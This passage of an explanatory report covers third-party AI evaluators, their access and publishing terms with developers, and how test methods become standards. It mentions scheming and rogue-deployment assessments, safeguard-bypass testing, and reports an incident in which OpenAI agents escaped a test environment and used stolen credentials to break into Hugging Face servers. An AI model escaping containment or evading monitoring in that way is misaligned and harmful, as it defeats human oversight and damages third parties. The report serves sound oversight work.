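# Third-party AI evaluation bodies as a link between assessors, standards bodies and developers

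## What is a third-party evaluation body, and whom does it connect?

A third-party evaluation body is an organisation, neither developer nor customer, that tests AI systems or reviews the safety practices of the companies that build them. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of the questions concern severe harm, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, and whether the developer's safeguards hold when a determined person tries to get round them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has pushed for legislation on independent verification, estimated that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026).

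Eight bodies recur in any account of the field:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR lives mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access from them.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing aims of its own.
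- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research organisation whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum.
- SecureBio, another nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for audits of frontier developers. A former OpenAI policy chief founded it, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).
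- The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluators, with speakers from Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and METR at its launch. It wrote AEF-1, a standard of December 2025 on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation.
- UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models before and after release.
- US CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart. It belongs to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also drafts technical standards.

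### The terms

The word "third" comes from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. In a first-party assessment, the maker assesses its own work, as OpenAI does when it tests a new model under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. In a second-party assessment, the buyer does this instead. For example, a bank might test a model on its own fraud cases before signing a contract. A third party is independent of both maker and buyer. SecureBio testing an OpenAI model is a typical example, and the government institutes also qualify, at least when their governments are not buying the model themselves.

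An evaluation is a test or structured study of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. METR's "time horizon", for example, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. Usage of the term varies. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reserves "evaluation" for a single test and uses "assessment" for the broader judgement based on tests, documents and interviews together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from AVERI, applies "evaluation" to organisations as well as models.

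An audit checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk comes close to an audit because METR drew on private evidence and judged the company's own analysis.

Certification goes further, with a third party stating in writing that a product or organisation meets a standard. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI work, but the certificate covers management procedures, not what a particular model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, said the science was too young for outside tests of models to serve as a certificate of safety. In September 2026, evaluators and companies told NPR that the science still fell well short of ensuring that systems behave as people intend.

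In accreditation, a higher body formally recognises that evaluators are competent and impartial. The example for frontier AI is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues sketch an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and endorsements by specialty.

### Why a developer's own tests do not settle the matter

The developer knows far more than its readers about how it got a result, and the method can matter a great deal. According to OpenAI's playbook, when UK AISI raised a model's budget on its simulated cyber-attack range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. Someone who saw only the score from the smaller budget would think the model much weaker than it is.

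Developers also gain from a good result. A company that wants to ship quickly and hold its market position must also decide whether its system is too dangerous to ship. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, which can happen without dishonesty. They also point to groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team stop voicing their doubts. Market competition adds to the problem because a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety, and customers have no way to tell the two apart.

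Much of the evidence has to stay confidential, so developers cannot publish everything. A detailed account of how a model might help with a pathogen would help an attacker, and so would a full description of the safeguards. Other details are trade secrets. Someone therefore has to examine evidence that the public cannot see and report what follows from it. Buck of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, calls this "evidence-laundering". He says he means nothing sinister by the term, only that the conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state. Readers who could not check the developer cannot check the assessor either, so they have to trust the assessor instead. This is an improvement only if the assessor is competent and has less to lose than the developer from a bad result.

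There is some evidence that outside evaluators find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which UK AISI and US CAISI identified problems that developers then fixed, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes with concrete improvements to its systems. Both accounts come from parties that favour the arrangement, and neither shows how many problems the tests missed. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, however, treats outside work only as a complement to internal testing and never a replacement, because internal teams know their systems best. This view serves developers' interests, but it is correct as far as it goes, since an outsider with a week's access will not know a model as well as its builders do.

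### The three links

Evaluators give specialists access to models. A virologist may know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, but she ordinarily cannot try an unreleased model with its filters off. SecureBio employs people with that background and gets them access to the model. Similarly, OpenAI reports that a US CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents searched for weaknesses in its agent products.

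A developer can also recruit specialists directly, without an evaluator. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Besides introducing developers to specialists, an evaluator such as SecureBio chooses its own methods, keeps some of its test questions from every developer, and publishes its own report alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate.

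The second link runs from standards to developers. Standards for AI testing tend to be general, so someone has to turn them into actual tests. In its outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST expected to offer a framework without prescribing particular methods, because the methods change too fast. The European Commission is using outside organisations to develop tests for the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that won a three-year contract to build existing biology tests into the Commission's assessment framework and write new ones where coverage is thin.

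The link between assessors and standards bodies is still the weakest. The Frontier Model Forum conceded in August 2025 that there were no technical standards for frontier capability evaluations, so assessors designed their studies differently and their results were hard to compare. AEF-1 has since helped with the conditions of an evaluation, such as access and conflicts of interest, but it does not set a limit on how much biology a model may know.

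Evaluators also need to share what they learn with the people who write standards. METR belongs to the consortium that NIST set up in 2023 with more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines for AI measurement, and it gives technical help to the European AI Office. Government institutes share what they learn through the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which offers guidance for outside evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI expects agreed practices like these to make evaluations easier to compare. US CAISI brought its own draft guidance on automated benchmarks to the network's discussions, according to NIST (2026).

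Developers also comment on draft standards directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and offered its own reports as material. An evaluator that has tested several companies' models can compare those companies' practices, which no single developer is in a position to do.

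### One claim, from developer to reader

The developer has to define a claim such as "this model gives no serious help with biological weapons" before anyone can test it. It has to specify whether the claim covers novices with no laboratory experience, trained virologists, or both, and how much help counts as serious. It then decides which version of the model to give the evaluator, which safeguards to switch off, and how long the evaluator will have access.

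OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. These included the launch candidate and a "railfree" version with neither filters nor trained refusals. OpenAI also suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of the method.

The evaluator then decides whether the access is good enough, which tests bear on the claim, and how far the results apply. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes four knowledge tests, three tests in which the model worked through long tasks with software tools, and open-ended questioning by staff scientists. The model beat every human expert in the comparison on all four knowledge tests. Its largest gain over GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, was about nine percentage points, to 68%, on a test of niche facts that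 only a handful of specialists know. The scientists found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks (work that can serve good or harmful ends), but that a human still had to guide it because of its lapses of judgement.

After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards. The model answered 99% of harmless prompts properly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

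SecureBio's summary gives scores and expert impressions but doesn't judge whether the model is safe overall. Since the model outscores experts, OpenAI could not argue that it is safe because it lacks knowledge. A claim of safety would have to rest on the safeguards, the restricted list of users, and the gap between answering questions well and doing the laboratory work. The refusal rate weakens the case for the safeguards. Measuring the gap requires a different kind of study, in which people attempt harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model.

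The evaluator must also decide what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sorting biology results into those that can be made public, those for trusted experts only, and those that should stay private. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer may flag confidential business information for removal but cannot hide a poor result.

The developer uses the findings to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. The reader, who may be a regulator, an insurer or a hospital choosing a supplier, decides whether to rely on the claim. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that, for this, evaluators have to explain why they built a test and which settings its results apply to. Readers also need to know what the evaluator had no time to do. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed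 to five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, and got four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio cut its scope and disclosed that it had done so. A reader who missed that disclosure would give the result too much weight.

### What outside assessment is for, and the forms it takes

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment. One is confirmation, in which an assessor checks whether the developer did its own assessment properly. The assessor may rerun the tests, examine whether they measure what the developer says they measure, or follow the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. To learn how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if malicious users got hold of it, OpenAI retrained the model to be as harmful as possible. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI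 asked outside experts to review the method and changed the procedure in response. This kind of review can expose a bad design but can't catch a mistake in running the experiment.

Robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods, which the assessor chooses. These methods include METR's time horizon measurements, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. If several groups reach the same answer using different methods, confidence in it should rise.

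In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as when biosecurity specialists help design an internal test. This may well improve the test, but the outsiders are helping with the developer's assessment, not checking it. A company that says it "worked with third parties" may therefore have had no independent check.

The assessments themselves range from a test of one ability to a review of an entire company.

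| Kind | What the assessor examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What a model can do in one field | SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test |
| Human uplift study | Whether people do a task better with the model than with, say, a search engine | A method UK AISI uses for misuse risks |
| Behaviour test | What a model tends to do, including when it may be hiding something | Apollo Research's scheming tests |
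| Safeguard test | Whether refusals and filters survive attack | UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5, which found one attack that worked across OpenAI's whole set of malicious cyber queries |
| Review of evidence | The developer's data and reasoning | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report |
| Public rating | What companies disclose about their practices | SaferAI's ratings of risk management |
| Company audit | Models, security and governance together, with non-public access | The proposal of Brundage and colleagues |

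Buck distinguishes assessors that produce new facts from those that analyse existing facts, most of which will come from the company. He thinks the skills differ so much that one organisation need not do both, and he finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two. The shortage of people who know both AI testing and a field such as virology supports his view. Brundage and colleagues partly address his point by allowing for subcontractors and consortia, in which a lead auditor draws on specialists.

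They argue that audits should cover the whole company because an unreleased model can still do harm if it is used inside the firm or stolen, and a test of the public product would miss both risks. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The best current practice reaches the first level. The second requires more non-public information and a view of the company as a whole, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level. Under a September 2026 plan, Anthropic would give embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access like that of its own employees. This is a step towards deeper scrutiny, though Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote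 Anthropic's AI tools to companies.

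## What access and publishing rights have developers granted?

An evaluator who has only the public version of a model can show that the model is able to do something dangerous, but can rarely show that it isn't. If the model fails a test, the cause might be a lack of ability, but it might also be a trained refusal, a filter between the model and the user, or a poorly worded question. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that caps on the number of queries can leave too few results for a statistically significant finding, and that a test that starts after release comes too late to inform the decision to release. Evaluators need the developer's consent for anything beyond the public version of a closed model, so the terms of that consent largely determine what they can find out.

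### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator with access to an unfiltered version of the model can rule out refusals and filters as the reason for a failure, and so better estimate the most the model can do. According to Charnock and colleagues, reasoning traces, the text a model writes on the way to an answer, can help distinguish a true limit from a refusal or an apparent underperformance, and can expose dangerous lines of reasoning. Traces are useful for this only to the extent that they reflect what actually drives the model's behavior.

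All of this is still black-box access, in which the evaluator sends queries and reads the model's responses. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Scores based on log-probabilities vary less than scores based on a sample of finished answers. White-box access adds everything else, including activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and the ability to train the model further. An evaluator with this access can look for abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

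A developer can let evaluators run white-box analyses through a controlled interface while the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on its own servers. Developers that publish their weights cannot control access this way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's assessments and marks those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having had no company involvement.

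Even a thorough examination of a finished model may not show how it came to behave as it does. If a model scores well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down, it may accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it on that kind of test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, argues that evaluators can tell which is true only from training data and evaluation logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

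Staff can tell an evaluator which records exist and what is missing from them. In its review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages cut from the public version, and replies to more than two dozen questions. Written replies give the company's considered position, while interviews also let the evaluator follow up on answers that seem inconsistent.

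Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. They wrote them for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers that sign must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code leaves the word open, but it mentions best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" processes, and the proposed levels follow this wording:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and the authors equate it with best practice.
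- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. This is their reading of the state of the art.
- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a step-change in capability, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

The match between access levels and the Code is the authors' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They consider time separately from access level, since an evaluator with deep access for four days may learn less than one with shallow access for a month. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

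The levels were written for tests of dangerous capabilities, but most of the agreements developers made in the autumn of 2026 concern whether models behave as intended during training and inside the company, and whether the company would notice if they didn't. Access to records and staff matters more for these questions than for a biology test.

### The security risks of access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and details of its architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered model to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

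Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out these risks more fully. They wrote for RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and individual consultations that involved 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. They list seven categories of risk:

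- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised credentials, such as stolen passwords
- access that persists after it should have ended

They rate each risk against six types of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data, evaluation data and the computers the model runs on. A developer can use the ratings to choose precautions that fit the access it is granting. The ratings also make a blanket refusal harder to justify, because sharing evaluation data doesn't carry the same risk as sharing the weights.

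The precautions are technical, procedural or contractual, and Hurel and colleagues assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The precautions follow familiar information security principles, such as giving people only the access their task needs, ending that access on a set date, and planning as though an intruder had already got in. Charnock and colleagues give examples from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

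Evaluators need their own security because an attacker who can't breach a developer's systems may try the smaller organisation that holds its secrets. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

The security principle of minimum access conflicts with the purpose of an open-ended investigation. If an evaluator has a fixed list of tests, the developer can work out what it needs and withhold the rest, but an evaluator looking for unanticipated problems can't say in advance which records will matter. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI resolve this conflict differently.

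### METR's work across four companies, and on the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, resulted from an arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made the deployment hard to stop.

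Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning traces, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed approval for the report itself.

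The companies still kept considerable power. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

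METR says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers lose a comparison that METR was well placed to make. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that they are wrong.

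In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In METR's next major assignment, OpenAI let it and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR's team consisted of two employees and a contractor, CNBC (2026) reported. METR published its findings in late August.

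The evaluators were investigating a specific event, so they already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look. They also depended on OpenAI staff to guide them through the records. Tomek Korbak, the safety researcher who was their main technical contact, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers in the field, including some at Apollo, believe outsiders permanently stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. That is hard to know, because a small team with an agreed set of questions might have been looking at something else that week.

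### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They have company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic told its staff they could share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

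Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details where the stakes justify it, after an internal check. To reduce the chance of leaks, METR has separated the team from its other employees, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

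METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's cuts against four criteria, so it could at least tell readers whether the missing passages mattered.

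METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access than METR but have similar publishing rights. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

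Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set out four conditions for outside evaluators of frontier models: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restriction. The bottom tier does not meet the publishing condition, so by Anthropic's own criteria SecureBio's current review falls short of a full external evaluation.

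The terms changed during negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The difficulty remains that a fact about how a company trains its models can be both a valuable secret and central to the risk.

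Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic invited METR and set the terms with it, while banks do not choose their examiners.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI said that assessors would receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". This could include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers and engineers responsible (announcement quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

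Outside testing at OpenAI previously focused on models close to release. OpenAI has given evaluators early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyber attack skills. The November agreements extend outside testing to training and to what models do inside the company.

Apollo's terms are public in the most detail. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

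- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo's access depends on the claims it is assessing. To judge the training incentives, for example, it will see relevant code and data, and records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for its outputs. Those records include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

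METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It sets its own priorities and can examine unfinished versions of the model, their outputs and the monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

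Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though they will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it would be supplementation, because Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI improve its models.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Duration | Output | What the developer can remove |
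|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Most capable internal models with raw reasoning traces; non-public information on capabilities, use and monitoring | One month, February to March 2026 | A private report for each company and one public report | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, offices and staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | From October 2026 | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance |
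| SecureBio with Anthropic | Narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | One review | A review of that chapter | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, code, data, training records and approved staff | Four months | Two public reports | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| METR with OpenAI | Model versions, outputs and monitoring records from one training run | First phase | An assessment of alignment; another, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Confidential information |
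| Transluce with OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | First phase | Findings on gaps and possible improvements | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | First phase | Findings for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published | Confidential information |

Apollo also agreed to limits on publishing undisclosed information that it learns from OpenAI staff. It can publish the information if it can establish it independently, perhaps from training records. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI for a formal attestation confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the staff member said.

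There is a reasonable case for requiring attestation, since engineers misremember things or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer. But by requesting attestation, Apollo also reveals to OpenAI what it has heard, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who said it. OpenAI also has the least reason to confirm remarks that contradict its official account, which are the kind an evaluator would most want to report.

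### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

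Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its researchers, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed by then, wrote that embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He said that Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to walk the promise back quietly.

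OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

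The critics are right that the programme doesn't fulfil the pledge, since an ordinary employee doesn't need clearance to talk to a colleague in another team. The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but Anthropic faced the same problem a month earlier and still gave METR's team much broader access. The programme can still be useful, because Apollo can test its four claims against training records that outsiders have rarely seen, and it has agreed with OpenAI that it may describe the limits of its work in public. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations for similar reasons, but insists that they do not fulfil the pledge. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

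### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, says an investigation found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, but did not say what the breach was. It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it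 has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

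Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which version is correct, because the evidence would be in an investigation that the company has not published. It may have legal reasons for keeping the details of a personnel matter private.

Whether OpenAI dismissed the three for safety advocacy or for a genuine breach, the effect on the remaining employees may be much the same. If the reason was advocacy, speaking to evaluators is dangerous, and if it was a breach, the public explanation doesn't show what crossed the line. A cautious engineer would say less to METR or Apollo either way. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. This is one side's account, but the fear it describes is reasonable.

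The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, maintain open dialogue with researchers elsewhere, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Apollo's terms partly meet the last request, because employees on the approved list know that the company has sanctioned the conversation. The terms do little for an employee who has noticed something wrong but isn't on the list. That person can contact Apollo, but OpenAI will learn of it early in the conversation.

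### The terms against the Forum's five conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They include people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so evaluators helped set the terms they would like to work under. The letter lists five minimum conditions, and neither company meets all of them.

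To be independent, evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments. Accenture, however, has a commercial relationship with Anthropic of the kind the letter rules out.

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on range of views and expertise in one respect, because it has four organisations in the top tier and Anthropic has one. However, all four concentrate on alignment and safeguards in the first phase. Anthropic does have a biology specialist, SecureBio, which can't yet publish without permission. The signatories also want companies to encourage evaluators to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's own staff.

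**Transparency.** The signatories would allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's predefined categories come close to this. OpenAI's right to remove "confidential information" is wider, because almost anything inside a company may be confidential. However, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The signatories also say evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board. Neither Reuters' summary of the Anthropic terms nor UA.News' summary of Apollo's terms mentions this.

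**Protection from retaliation.** The letter calls for safeguards against vindictive lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less vulnerable to the loss of any one supporter. But funding doesn't guarantee access, because a developer can decline to renew an agreement. The condition also protects only evaluators, not employees who talk to them, even though the signatories want evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

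Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to this standard, though Anthropic also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. Apollo falls considerably further short because it is limited to an approved list of contacts and an agreed set of claims.

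Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, and two months later Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that don't satisfy it. The two decisions may be consistent, because an evaluator that waits for ideal terms learns nothing in the meantime, and a developer with no legal duty to agree can wait longer than a nonprofit.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have promised much less. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. A company could fulfil this pledge with anything from six evaluators working inside the firm to a short review of documents.

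Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, so METR has seen their internal models and some information about how the companies monitor those models. They agreed to take part for one month and could leave unannounced. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens for its assessments, but xAI was not one of the report's four participants. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have published terms for embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic or OpenAI.

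## How do evaluation methods become technical standards?

Most of the tests described so far are controlled by the organisation that wrote them. SecureBio decides how to score its virology questions, METR decides how to estimate a time horizon, and either can change its method from one model to the next. Someone has to write the method down and get other parties to agree to it before a second evaluator can run the test the same way or a regulator can ask for it by name. A formal technical standard is the most widely recognised way to do this, but it is also one of the slowest.

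### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, write standards for worldwide use. CEN and CENELEC do the same for Europe, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the standards that support the EU AI Act. National bodies, such as Germany's DIN, make up the membership and cast the votes. The steps are much the same in both systems. EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, was the first AI Act standard to go through all of them:

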